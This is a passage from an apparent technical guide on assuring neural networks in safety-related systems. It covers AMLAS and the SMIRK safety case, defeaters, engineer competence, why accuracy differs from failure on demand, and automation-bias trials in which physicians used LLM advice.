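- It doesn't produce hazardous outputs, whatever the input.

The first criterion is the hardest to meet. Kurd and Kelly want engineers to analyse what the network's internal parts do, because studying only its inputs and outputs leaves it a "black box". Nobody can fully analyse a network with millions of weights in this way. On a strict reading, the furnace network fails the criterion however well it does in tests.

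Freezing the weights after training largely satisfies the second criterion, but the network can then no longer adapt. A frozen network also repeats its mistakes consistently, so repeatability is useful mainly because it makes test results meaningful.

For the last criterion, Kurd and Kelly suggest monitors or limits on the output. These suit a controller that must never open a valve beyond a certain point, but not the furnace network, which can only cut the fuel or leave it on.

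None of the criteria includes a failure rate. A network that misses 6% of unstable flames sometimes produces a hazardous output, but the furnace may still meet its target because it also has a pressure switch. The criteria are therefore more useful as questions to ask about a network than as a pass-or-fail test.

### The six stages of AMLAS

The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* sets out a six-stage procedure for building a safety case. Each stage produces evidence and ends with an argument for what that evidence shows. AMLAS supplies a pattern for each argument, a diagram of linked claims that developers adapt to their own system.

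| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | Safety requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Safety requirements | The allocated requirements | Measurable requirements for the network; results of checking them |
| 3. Data management | The network's requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, internal test and verification data; a log; results of checking the data |
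| 4. Model learning | The network's requirements; development and internal test data | The network; a development log; internal test results |
| 5. Model verification | The network's requirements; verification data; the network | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | System safety requirements; descriptions of the system and its environment; the network; realistic scenarios | A log of expected errors; results of tests in the whole system |

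In Stage 2, developers have the difficult task of turning what the system must do into requirements they can measure. In one example, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. Developers can't train or test a network against that sentence alone, so they set more specific requirements. One is that the network must detect people with an accuracy of at least 93%. Another is that the box it draws around a person must be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.

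A network could meet both requirements and still be unsafe, for instance if the 7% it gets wrong includes most children. AMLAS therefore calls for a check that the measurable requirements preserve the original intent. Experts can review the requirements, or developers can simulate a system that only just meets them.

AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly networks that finish training before use. Its argument depends on engineers having allocated the right safety requirements to that component. Its patterns also include some claims without guidance on how to support them, such as the claim that the test computer adequately represents the one in service.

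Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) add in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that producing AMLAS evidence takes a lot of work and that developers have few tools to automate it.

### The SMIRK safety case

A Swedish team of researchers and companies followed all six stages for the SMIRK braking system and published the result as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. Even for this deliberately simple system, AMLAS required 34 items, from requirements to test logs. SMIRK exists only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle.

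When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then checks whether the object resembles the people in the training images, and simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the object passes all these checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake suddenly for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. The team judged that a driver could usually make up for a miss by braking, but could do nothing about ghost braking. The anomaly detector is meant to prevent ghost braking.

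The operating domain is limited to a rural road in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. It reserved three of the figures, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker, for the final verification images. Engineers who had not helped develop the network ran the verification.

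| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The verification report concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but the published figures don't support this. The written requirement allows at most 1% of five-image sequences to contain more than one miss, but the team's results table uses a limit of 3%. With the anomaly detector, SMIRK has more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it fails the requirement as written. Without the detector, it makes too many false detections, so neither version meets all four limits.

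The anomaly detector also made SMIRK miss nearly 18 times as many pedestrians within 50 metres. The team's breakdown by type of pedestrian shows that 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were in images of men, and the only man in the verification images was the construction worker. If about a third of the images within 50 metres showed him, SMIRK missed roughly 8% of those, which is above the 7% limit, even though its overall miss rate was 3.2%.

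The team examined the results for children closely because children had the most misses overall, mostly at long range. It did not discuss the construction worker. The weakness could matter because once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the scene. However, the car braked in all four of the main simulated drives that included the worker.

Those drives were among 25 that the team chose from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. The car braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one collision, the pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its original speed of 16 metres per second. In the other, the car had slowed from 11 to about 3 metres per second. The team counted both tests as passes because the safety requirement is to start braking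 when a collision is imminent. That is reasonable for a driver aid, since no brake can prevent every collision, but a manager who reads that SMIRK passed every test might assume that nobody was hit.

The weakest premise in SMIRK's argument is probably that meeting its limits makes the system safe. The team took the 93% figure from the example in AMLAS and adapted other limits from earlier research. It checked in the simulator that 93% was workable, but it did not derive any of the percentages from a tolerable rate of deaths or injuries.

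The developers acknowledge several other gaps. The anomaly detector is so unreliable at close range that SMIRK doesn't use it within 10 metres. With the detector on, SMIRK missed about 22% of pedestrians who were only partly in view. The simulated roads contain only what the team added, so the network was given few examples of things other than people. The radar signals are also simplified, and the safety case doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

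### Arguments for a conclusion already held

Critics of safety cases worry that a developer who has spent two years on a network will want it to pass, and so will collect favourable evidence and arrange it to support that conclusion. Chen and colleagues note that engineers sometimes draw the argument diagram to document decisions they have already made. The furnace case above would look just as tidy if the team had left out a test in which soot hid the flame.

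Bloomfield and Rushby designed *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a revised method for building safety cases, partly to reduce this bias. They want engineers to search for "defeaters" (reasons to doubt the case) and to build counter-cases for the opposite conclusion. The finished safety case records the defeaters and the responses to them.

The method in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) covers both rebutting and undercutting defeaters. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that a claim is false. If a plant reported that a weak flame had made both a camera network and a pressure switch give the wrong output, that would count against the claim that shared failures are rare. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true. If the 50 test episodes all came from five shifts, the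 test would no longer show that the network misses fewer than 6% of unstable flames, although that may still be the case.

Assurance 2.0 also divides arguments into five kinds of step, which makes defeaters easier to find. For the furnace, engineers make "acceptably safe" concrete as one explosion in 2,000 years, then substitute a limit of 1 failed demand in 200. They decompose that limit into claims about the network, the switch and shared causes, calculate the combined failure rate, and bring in the evidence for each claim. A critic can ask a different question at each step. For example, they can ask whether the decomposition leaves anything out, since the fuel valves have no failure rate of their own.

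If engineers can't refute a defeater, they have to change the system or the argument, or openly accept the remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day, and a defeater challenges the evidence for it. The paper also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby set no threshold for how much evidence is enough, so each team has to choose and justify its own.

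The search for defeaters can become a formality if the team lists only doubts it can easily answer. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) drew on 46 papers and found that engineers handle defeaters inconsistently and document them poorly, which makes it possible to mislead auditors. It proposes a standard card that records who raised a doubt, what it is, when and where it applies, why it matters and how the team dealt with it.

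A card for SMIRK might state that the anomaly detector rejects people in unfamiliar clothing, that the problem appeared in the verification images within 50 metres, and that the car may then fail to brake. It would also have to record a remedy, such as retraining the detector on more kinds of clothing, and the remaining risk. Gohar and colleagues tried their cards on two systems but have not yet tested whether engineers who use them find more faults.

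Teams can also limit bias by setting the rules for acceptance before they see the results. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, did this for the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing. An AI system wrote the program that produced the part's geometry, and the program passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses were also favourable, but Tan had decided beforehand to accept them only if they stayed stable as the calculation grid became finer. There was not enough evidence that they did, so Tan referred the stress results to engineering judgement instead of passing them.

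### Templates and box-ticking

A template makes it easy to produce a safety case without thinking much about safety. SMIRK's safety case shows this risk. For most stages, the closing argument is little more than a list of supporting documents, and readers have to work out for themselves how the documents justify the claim.

Templates help teams notice omissions. If a template includes a claim that the test data are sufficient and a team has nothing to support it, the gap is obvious. Lee and colleagues add that without shared categories, two organisations may mean different things by a "robustness claim". Their scheme classifies claims, arguments and evidence so that people can compare safety cases. Chen and colleagues check each phase of development under six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment.

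The safety case already contained the figures that showed SMIRK's problem with the construction worker, but someone had to compare them to find it. A complete set of headings would not have revealed the problem. The need for someone to make such comparisons is the main reason for independent assessment. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited outside organisations check whether the evidence is authentic and whether safety measures still work.

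Independence alone is not enough, since SMIRK's verification engineers were independent of the network's developers and still accepted the looser limit for missed sequences. An assessor also needs access to the detailed results and enough time to recalculate the important ones. SMIRK's developers deserve credit for publishing their figures, because outsiders could not have found these faults without them.

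If a company has one language model draft a safety case and another look for defeaters, the second may miss the same flaws as the first. Tan cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models, even among models from different companies. The second model can still suggest doubts worth checking, but its approval shouldn't count as an independent assessment.

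### Do process objectives affect behaviour?

A team can write every required document and still produce a network that misses weak flames. Kurd and Kelly therefore base their criteria on what the network does rather than on whether its developers followed routine procedures. By this reasoning, a regulator should examine the network's behaviour and not only the list of objectives.

Some objectives matter because test results mean little without them. For instance, the independent data check in the W-shaped process guards against test episodes leaking into training. The process also tests behaviour directly, before and after the network moves to its final computer. Kurd and Kelly accept that a safety case for a neural network may need both kinds of argument.

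A practical way to judge an objective is to ask which premise in the safety argument would become less certain if the team skipped it. If the team skipped the tests on the furnace controller, the 6% figure would have no support, because the original results came from a different computer. Skipping a report on why the team chose one training program over another would probably have little effect on the argument. Only evidence from real use can show whether companies that follow such objectives have fewer accidents.

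### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

The furnace network suits a traditional safety case fairly well. It has one task, its weights stay fixed, and specialists can usually tell whether a flame was unstable. Lee and colleagues argue that newer AI systems, such as large language models, often lack these advantages. Developers discover some of these models' abilities only after training. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against. The supplier may also update the model without notice.

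When there is no agreed right answer, developers often argue that a system is no worse than what it replaces. Suppose a language model advises furnace operators on how to respond to unusual readings, and a panel of engineers rates its advice as highly as the shift supervisors' advice. That shows the model is safe enough only if the supervisors' advice was safe enough, which the company may never have checked.

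Lee and colleagues propose linking each claim to current test and monitoring results, so the safety case changes with the system. They illustrate this with a government system that evaluates tenders, where a mistake can be unfair or expensive but is unlikely to injure anyone. For a system that can injure people, the company would also need a rule for what to do while the safety case is out of date. For example, if the supplier updates the model that advises the furnace operators, the company could withdraw the advice until someone has repeated the tests.

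## What engineers who are not machine-learning specialists need to know

How much people need to know about machine learning depends on the work they do. A careful reader could find the faults in SMIRK's safety case without knowing how to train a network, but other faults are hard to spot without some knowledge of machine learning. For example, an engineer who has never heard of data leakage probably won't ask whether frames from one recording ended up in both the training set and the test set.

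### Competence, awareness and certificates

Competence is the knowledge, skill and experience a person needs for a given safety task. Since its second edition in 2010, IEC 61508 has required people to be competent for every defined task they carry out on a safety-related system. Before then, competence was a firm requirement only for functional safety assessment, according to Process Engineering's *A fresh approach to functional safety*. Generowicz (2013) notes in *Competency Based Assessment in Functional Safety* that the standard leaves companies to decide how to define and assess competence.

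HSE's *Managing competence for safety-related systems* (2007) describes a method for assessing competence. A company lists the activities in each role and the knowledge, skills, experience and behaviour that each activity requires, then compares each person with those criteria. The effort should be in proportion to the risk.

Suppose an engineer's role includes accepting the supplier's test results for the furnace network. One criterion might be that the engineer can work out from a test report how many independent episodes it covers and which operating conditions it leaves out. The evidence could be a report that the engineer has already reviewed and a more experienced colleague has checked.

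Competence doesn't always transfer between jobs that look alike. HSE's example is a programmer who is competent to write engine-management software but doesn't know how a computer-controlled suspension fails. HSE would not consider this programmer fully competent to write suspension software until they learn this. An engineer who has approved a network for sorting bottles may not know that a worn nozzle can make a safe-looking flame go out. If the gap in knowledge is minor, the company can let the engineer do the work under closer supervision.

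General awareness means knowing that neural networks learn from examples and can give wrong outputs with high confidence when the input is unfamiliar. Someone who knows this may realise when to call for help, but doesn't know enough to judge a test report. Some roles need little more than this awareness. The 61508 Association's *Competence Guidelines* stress that people need to be competent for their assigned tasks, such as installing a pressure transmitter, but don't all need to be functional safety experts. A technician who replaces the furnace camera needs to know that a different lens may invalidate the tests and who must approve the change, but doesn't need to know how training adjusts the weights.

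A certificate usually shows that someone attended a course or passed an exam on a certain date. It is useful evidence of knowledge, but people can lose competence without noticing. HSE says experienced staff can become unaware of their limitations when technology changes or bad habits develop, so it recommends continued monitoring. *Competence assurance*, HSE's guide for inspectors of major-hazard sites, also warns against relying on one-off training and says companies should link competence to their hazard analysis.

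### What companies told HSE about their AI

HSE's Science Division collected 247 uses of AI in British industry, across 14 sectors (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors*). HSE staff supplied examples they knew of, and the researchers ran an anonymous online survey from August to November 2024, mainly through LinkedIn.

The survey had seven questions, most with free-text answers. One asked how respondents made sure their AI was reliable and unbiased. The researchers had no time to pilot the questions but discussed them with an AI interest group inside HSE. They removed 47 entries that were duplicates, wish lists or complaints about AI. That left 150 uses from the survey, so about 97 came from HSE staff.

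About a quarter of the uses were in health and safety management, such as drafting risk assessments, and 21% involved controlling plant or equipment. These shares are approximate because the researchers sorted the descriptions with a language-processing program, which was right on 84 of 100 entries they checked and put a third of all uses under "other". Some uses were plainly protective, such as a system that stops the bin lift on a refuse lorry from operating when a worker is in the danger zone.

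Respondents' knowledge varied widely. For computer vision, 23.5% of the answers about the type of technology were "don't know". Chambers and colleagues suspect that companies often buy complete camera systems without realising that they contain neural networks. Computer vision accounted for only about 25 of the 247 uses, so the percentage probably represents around six answers and is less precise than it looks. The real gap in knowledge could also be larger, because people who don't know that a product contains AI have little reason to answer a survey about AI.

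Respondents reported many kinds of assurance, including tests before use, monitoring, human approval of important decisions, and separate protective systems without AI. The study doesn't count how many respondents used each, so it can't show whether separate protective systems are common. Some descriptions would also need checking. For example, "third-party" review sometimes meant review by another part of the same company, and respondents reported adhering to standards such as TR 5469, which contains no requirements.

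Many respondents cited a shortage of people with the right technical skills, and some said that it took a long time to train staff to an acceptable level. But respondents chose to take part, many of them through LinkedIn, and Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the sample isn't statistically representative. They believe that professionals from every sector HSE regulates use LinkedIn, and the survey reached 14 of the 19 sectors they list. That is a wide range, but it doesn't show that the answers were typical. The study is good evidence that certain gaps in knowledge exist, but it can't show how common they are.

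One entry in the database describes a company that uses GPT-4, a large language model, to write safety documents with ">90% accuracy". It lists assurance as "N/A", although managers review the documents and the company uses the model only for low-risk tasks. The entry doesn't explain what the 90% measures. Every statement in a draft risk assessment may be accurate even if the draft leaves out a hazard.

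### Why "99% accurate" does not mean "fails on 1 demand in 100"

Accuracy is the share of all test cases that a network gets right. The probability of failure on demand depends only on how the network performs during demands, which for the furnace network are episodes of instability.

Suppose three suppliers each test a network on the same 1,000 independent recordings, 10 of an unstable flame and 990 of a stable one. Each network makes 10 mistakes, so each supplier can truthfully advertise 99% accuracy.

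| Network | Unstable flames missed, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 990 | Accuracy | Share of demands missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 99% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 5 | 99% | 50% |
| C | 0 | 10 | 99% | 0% |

Network A never cuts the fuel when it should, whereas Network C always did so in the test, and its only mistakes were false alarms. An engineer who takes "99% accurate" to mean "fails on 1 demand in 100" would treat all three networks as equally safe.

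The general relationship is simple. Let d be the share of dangerous cases in the test, m the share of those that the network misses, and f the share of safe cases that cause false alarms. Then

error rate = d × m + (1 − d) × f.

In this test, d is 0.01 and the error rate is 0.01, so m can be anything from 0 to 1. The engineer's reading would be right if the network had the same error rate on stable and unstable flames, because m and f would then both be 0.01. It would also be right if every test case were a demand. Neither is likely unless someone has designed the network or the test that way.

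Including more dangerous cases in the test narrows the range of possible miss rates. If 500 recordings show unstable flames and 500 show stable ones, a network with 99% accuracy makes 10 mistakes. It could therefore miss up to 10 of the 500 unstable flames, or 2%, which is four times the furnace's original limit of 0.5%.

The mixture of stable and unstable flames in the test recordings can also change a network's measured accuracy, even if the network stays the same. Suppose a network misses 20% of unstable flames and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of stable ones. Its expected accuracy is about 99.3% if 1 recording in 100 shows an unstable flame, but only about 90% if half of them do. A supplier could raise the advertised figure just by adding recordings of stable flames.

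Network C detected all 10 unstable flames in the test, but 10 is too few to show that it is safe enough. This result shows, at 95% confidence, only that C misses no more than about 26% of unstable flames.

To judge a test, the engineer needs to know how many demands the network caught, how many it missed, how many false alarms it raised, and how many safe cases it correctly left alone. These should be counts of independent episodes, broken down by each important operating condition.

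### The safety engineer

A safety engineer has to turn a hazard into a requirement and judge whether the evidence shows that the system meets it. The engineer needs to know enough machine learning to understand where the test cases came from and how the developers chose the network, but not enough to design one. The engineer should also be able to separate the parts of the system that ordinary functional safety standards can cover, as the IET recommends, so that the specialists can concentrate on the rest.

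Engineers who know the plant are often best placed to notice what is missing from the training data. For example, an engineer who maintains a furnace probably knows that a partly blocked burner is a realistic fault, but a data scientist may not.

The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, and eight other American and allied agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in 2025. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance's fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead is a useful exercise in spotting omissions.

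The only risk listed in that assessment is that a wrong prediction could lead the company to replace equipment too early. A safety engineer should immediately ask about the opposite error, where the system misses a failing generator and someone is standing next to it when it breaks. The assessment also sets targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but gives no number for missed failures. A company could meet the cost target for a while by skipping necessary inspections.

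### The independent assessor

An independent assessor checks the work of the people who built the system. The IET's *competency framework for independent safety assessors* covers auditing skills, knowledge of the technology and the law, and the personal qualities needed to stay independent. Assessors have to review documents, audit processes, carry out their own analyses and present their findings. Aston University and Lloyd's Register wrote their guidelines with assessors of conventional software in mind, so the idea that they can learn to assess neural networks is old.

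For a neural network, the assessor should be able to recalculate the main results from the detailed data and trace each one to a requirement. Differences in terminology can cause misunderstandings. In AMLAS, "verification data" means the final test data, but in the IET's 2024 publication it means data that developers use to tune the network. If an assessor asks whether a team tuned its network on the verification data, the team may truthfully say yes without having done anything wrong. It is safer to ask what the developers did with each data set.

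Assessors also need to recognise when a question is beyond them. HSE's description of a competent person includes an appreciation of one's own limitations and a willingness to point them out. An assessor who can't tell whether a supplier's method of splitting the data is sound should bring in a specialist and record this in the assessment. Accepting the supplier's explanation because it sounds expert would defeat the purpose of an independent check.

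### The buyer

A buyer should first find out whether the job needs a neural network. *Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, 2001) summarises a two-year programme with 24 companies based in Britain, which found that networks could improve the monitoring and control of industrial processes, but that their use might not be justified in many applications. Networks have improved greatly since then, so the finding is weak evidence of what they can do today. Buyers still need to compare them with simpler methods, and CISA likewise wants companies to consider established technology before choosing AI.

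Some industrial devices now come with AI built in, so a buyer may acquire a neural network without asking for one. CISA recommends contracts that require suppliers to explain the AI features, list the software components and disclose where the models run. Suppliers should also tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. CISA wants buyers to ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and to keep control over switching AI features on or off.

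Requirements for staff deserve the same care. In its *Functional safety handbook*, ABB, which supplies safety systems, complains of customers who demand "certified engineers" without fully understanding what they are asking for. A more useful contract would name the task, such as checking that no test episode was also used in training, and require evidence that the person has done similar work.

### The senior manager

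Senior managers rarely inspect test data, but they decide how much testing the company pays for and whether to delay a launch for it. HSE therefore includes managers in its competence guidance, even those who mainly make financial and commercial decisions. Generowicz reports that at least 90% of 35 major incidents between 1987 and 2012 involved several systematic failures, and argues that the underlying problems tend to be in management. Yet functional safety courses had been aimed almost entirely at technical staff. The incident figures are a strong reason to include managers, though they don't prove that training them would have prevented any of the incidents.

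The IET wrote its 2024 publication for non-specialists. In *Safe use of AI on the edge*, Lenton describes it as high-level advice for senior managers who are not specialists, and explains that it is not a rule book or an approved method of software development. The publication covers ten subjects, from hazard analysis and data to security, maintenance and the law. The IET cautions that following the advice may not be enough to comply with the law.

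The publication is a good source of questions, but managers should check its technical explanations with a specialist. For example, the IET attributes overfitting to too much data, when the usual problem is closer to too little. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass exactly through ten measurements, including their noise, but it generally can't do so with 1,000. A manager who believed the IET's explanation might refuse to pay for more recordings when the network needed them.

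Managers can do a lot without this kind of knowledge. They can insist on knowing what happens when the network is wrong, give someone the authority to stop using it, and make sure that person won't suffer for doing so. CISA wants commitment from the chief executive and the head of information security, so that the company considers the risks alongside the product's features. It also says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial plant.

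The questions below turn the advice for the four roles into something to ask a supplier. The poor answers are invented.

| Who asks | Question | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineer | How many independent demands did you test, and how many did the network miss? | "It is 99% accurate." |
| Safety engineer | Which faults and abnormal conditions do the training data include? | "We recorded a full year of normal running." |
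| Assessor | Who saw the final test data, and when? | "The developers used them to pick the best version." |
| Assessor | Can I have the results for each operating condition? | "The average is in the summary." |
| Buyer | Does the product contain a learned model, and where does it run? | "That is commercially confidential." |
| Buyer | Will you tell us before you change the model? | "Updates are automatic." |
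| Buyer | What protects people if we switch the AI off? | "You won't need to switch it off." |
| Senior manager | What happens when the network is wrong? | "The operator will notice." |
| Senior manager | Who can order us to stop using it? | "We would have to discuss that." |

### Courses and certificates

Engineers can already take well-established courses in functional safety. Generowicz compared the main ones in 2013, and some details may have changed since.

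| Certificate | Teaching | Main conditions in 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| FS Engineer (TÜV Rheinland) | Usually three days in a classroom | Exam on the fourth day; engineering degree or equivalent; three years in functional safety |
| FS Expert (TÜV Rheinland) | None; candidates develop their own course and exam | Ten years in functional safety |
| Certified Functional Safety Expert | Self-study allowed | At least 80% in an exam; practical experience, with credit for an engineering degree |
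| ISA84 SIS Expert | Three courses totalling eight days; self-study allowed | Three multiple-choice exams |

TÜV Rheinland, a German testing and certification company, insisted on classroom discussion in its functional safety courses because many questions in the field have no single right answer. The International Society of Automation (ISA) instead tested candidates against a fixed curriculum.

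STFC's *SC40*, a safety code from a British public research body, requires training on topics that include the safety lifecycle, tolerable risk, safety functions and methods for setting a SIL. An engineer could master all of these topics without examining a training set. Staff must repeat the training at least every five years, and departments must also train people on the particular systems they work on. Five years is a long time in machine learning, so anyone who approves networks probably needs to update their knowledge of the field more often.

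The Certified Functional Safety Expert programme described its certificate as proof of the competence that safety standards require, whereas ISA regarded its own certificates as recognition of education only. Generowicz, who holds TÜV Rheinland's expert certificate, agrees with ISA. An exam can test whether someone understands common-cause failures or can calculate a probability of failure on demand, but it can't practicably test whether they can judge the relevance of failure data, write a complete specification or assess the effect of a change. Work on neural networks depends heavily on the last three abilities.

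This comparison covers entry rules, teaching and exams, not whether engineers with certificates make fewer mistakes at work. A company could get better evidence by giving engineers test reports with deliberate faults, such as frames from one episode in both training and test data, or an accuracy figure in place of a miss rate. It could count how many faults they find before a course, just after it and six months later, using a different report each time. Colleagues who hadn't yet taken the course could do the same exercises to show how much of any improvement came from practice.

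### Who should learn what

One view is that safety engineers should learn machine learning. They already know the hazards, and an engineer who can't follow an explanation of the test data has to trust the supplier. CISA wants plant teams to learn the basics of AI so they can interpret and check its outputs. But a short course might make engineers confident enough to approve a network while leaving them unable to find a subtle fault in its data.

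Others would start by teaching the people who build the networks about safety. Developers decide what to label and which errors to penalise, often long before a safety engineer sees the project. If they know that missing an unstable flame is far worse than raising a false alarm, they can account for this from the beginning. The IET wants data scientists to understand that a badly tuned algorithm can endanger people directly or make a protective system act more often. It also notes that engineering disciplines have absorbed the lessons of past accidents so deeply that their members may no longer state them. Newcomers can't easily learn lessons that nobody mentions. But even a well-taught developer won't know a particular furnace as well as the people who run it.

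In a mixed team, no one person has to know everything, and both the IET and CISA recommend combining expertise. But a mixed team can still miss a fault if each specialist assumes that another has checked for it. For example, the data scientist may assume that the safety engineer's list of operating conditions is complete, while the safety engineer assumes that the data scientist would notice a gap in the recordings. Cost is another difficulty. Participants at a workshop hosted by HSE, described in the Hazards Forum's *AI workshop*, asked whether smaller industries would have the skills to develop and monitor a safety case, and called for a plan to develop AI skills in Britain.

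A mixed team with some overlap in knowledge is probably best for a network that performs a safety function. The safety engineer should be able to recalculate the miss rate, and the data scientist should be able to explain why the fuel must be off within two seconds. The team can then assign each shared assumption to a named person and have someone from the other discipline check it.

A small company that can't afford such a team could hire a specialist for the hardest questions, but it can also reduce the number of hard questions. If the furnace has an independent pressure switch, it is much easier to test whether the network meets its target, and engineers who know pressure switches well can assess a large part of the protection themselves.

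## What operators and other users need to be aware of

Operators see a neural network's output many times a shift and have to decide how thoroughly to check each result. They rarely choose the network they work with, and few of them ever see a test report.

### Automation bias, over-reliance and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission and errors of omission. A furnace operator makes an error of commission by following wrong advice, such as raising the load because a network has rated a failing flame as stable. An operator makes an error of omission by ignoring a strange noise from the burner because the screen shows no alarm.

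Over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability justifies. Automation bias is one cause, but an operator may also over-rely on a network because the manual exaggerates its abilities or the shift leaves no time to check its output. People can also rely on a system too little, often because of false alarms. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a language model did not significantly improve physicians' reasoning, although the model alone did better than the physicians.

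Loss of skill is a decline in people's ability to do the job without the machine. It can happen even if the machine is always right.

Trust in a network is justified when it matches how reliable the network is in the current conditions. Suppose a network's advice on air settings is right 98 times in 100, and operators working alone are right 90 times in 100. An operator who follows all the advice will make fewer mistakes than one who ignores it. But if the safety case depends on operators catching nine in ten of the network's dangerous errors, the operator who follows all the advice is over-relying on it, because they will catch none. Managers therefore need to know what operators do when the network is wrong, because they can't measure over-reliance by counting how often operators agree with it.

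### What a user must be told

The IET wants users to know what a system can and can't do, where it is designed to work, and where its behaviour is unknown. Operators also need to know which situations to watch for. For the furnace network, a notice beside the screen might read as follows.

| Subject | Information for the operator |
|---|---|
| Purpose | The network watches for an unstable flame and cuts the fuel. It does not detect gas leaks. |
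| Operating domain | Natural gas, 40–100% load, and no more than 20% of the light lost to soot. It does not protect the furnace in the first 60 seconds after lighting. |
| Known failure conditions | It is most likely to miss an unstable flame when the load is below 45% and the window is dirty. |
| Confidence score | "95% stable" means that about 1 in 20 flames with this score is unstable, and more if the window is dirty. |
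| When to override | Cut the fuel if the pressure gauge swings past the red mark or you doubt the flame, whatever the screen shows. After a trip, do not relight until a second person has checked the burner. |
| Reporting a fault | Save the images within the hour, before the camera overwrites them, and call the shift supervisor. |

One operator can cut the fuel, but relighting requires two people, because a needless shutdown mainly loses production, while relighting when it isn't safe can cause an explosion. The rule also refers to a gauge because people don't always feel doubt when they should. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a diagnostic aid was right and 40.0% of the time when it was wrong, but their confidence did not rise and fall with the aid's accuracy.

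Performance figures also need to be explained in plain terms. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that benchmark scores may mean little to ordinary users and suggests simpler summaries of what to expect. An operator learns more from "It may miss 6 unstable flames in 100" than from an accuracy figure.

### Trials with physicians trained in AI

A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested whether people who have studied AI still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of them received recommendations without errors. For the other half,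 the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group gave average scores of 84.9% to those with error-free advice and 73.3% to those with faulty advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference in scores was 14 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

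These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the faulty cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to bad advice after 20 hours of training. The trial doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it. The comparison group received correct advice, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, gives better evidence of harm because wrong advice reduced accuracy below what participants achieved without AI.

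*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a similar trial from 2026, tested a remedy. In it, 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice again contained errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average of three language models from different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be slight or substantial.

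The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which one helped. The traffic light is a monitor, so its value depends on how many errors it catches. If the three models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light may make physicians more likely to accept bad advice. A light based on the runway monitors described earlier would often mislead a pilot.

### Explanations, warnings and deciding first

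Explanations may not help users notice bad advice, though designers often add them for that purpose. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites an experiment in which explanations increased trust in both correct and incorrect suggestions. Links to sources, by contrast, made people more likely to accept correct suggestions and less likely to accept wrong ones. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested tutors and lay people on decisions about teaching, and found that highlighting parts of the text made no significant difference to over-reliance.

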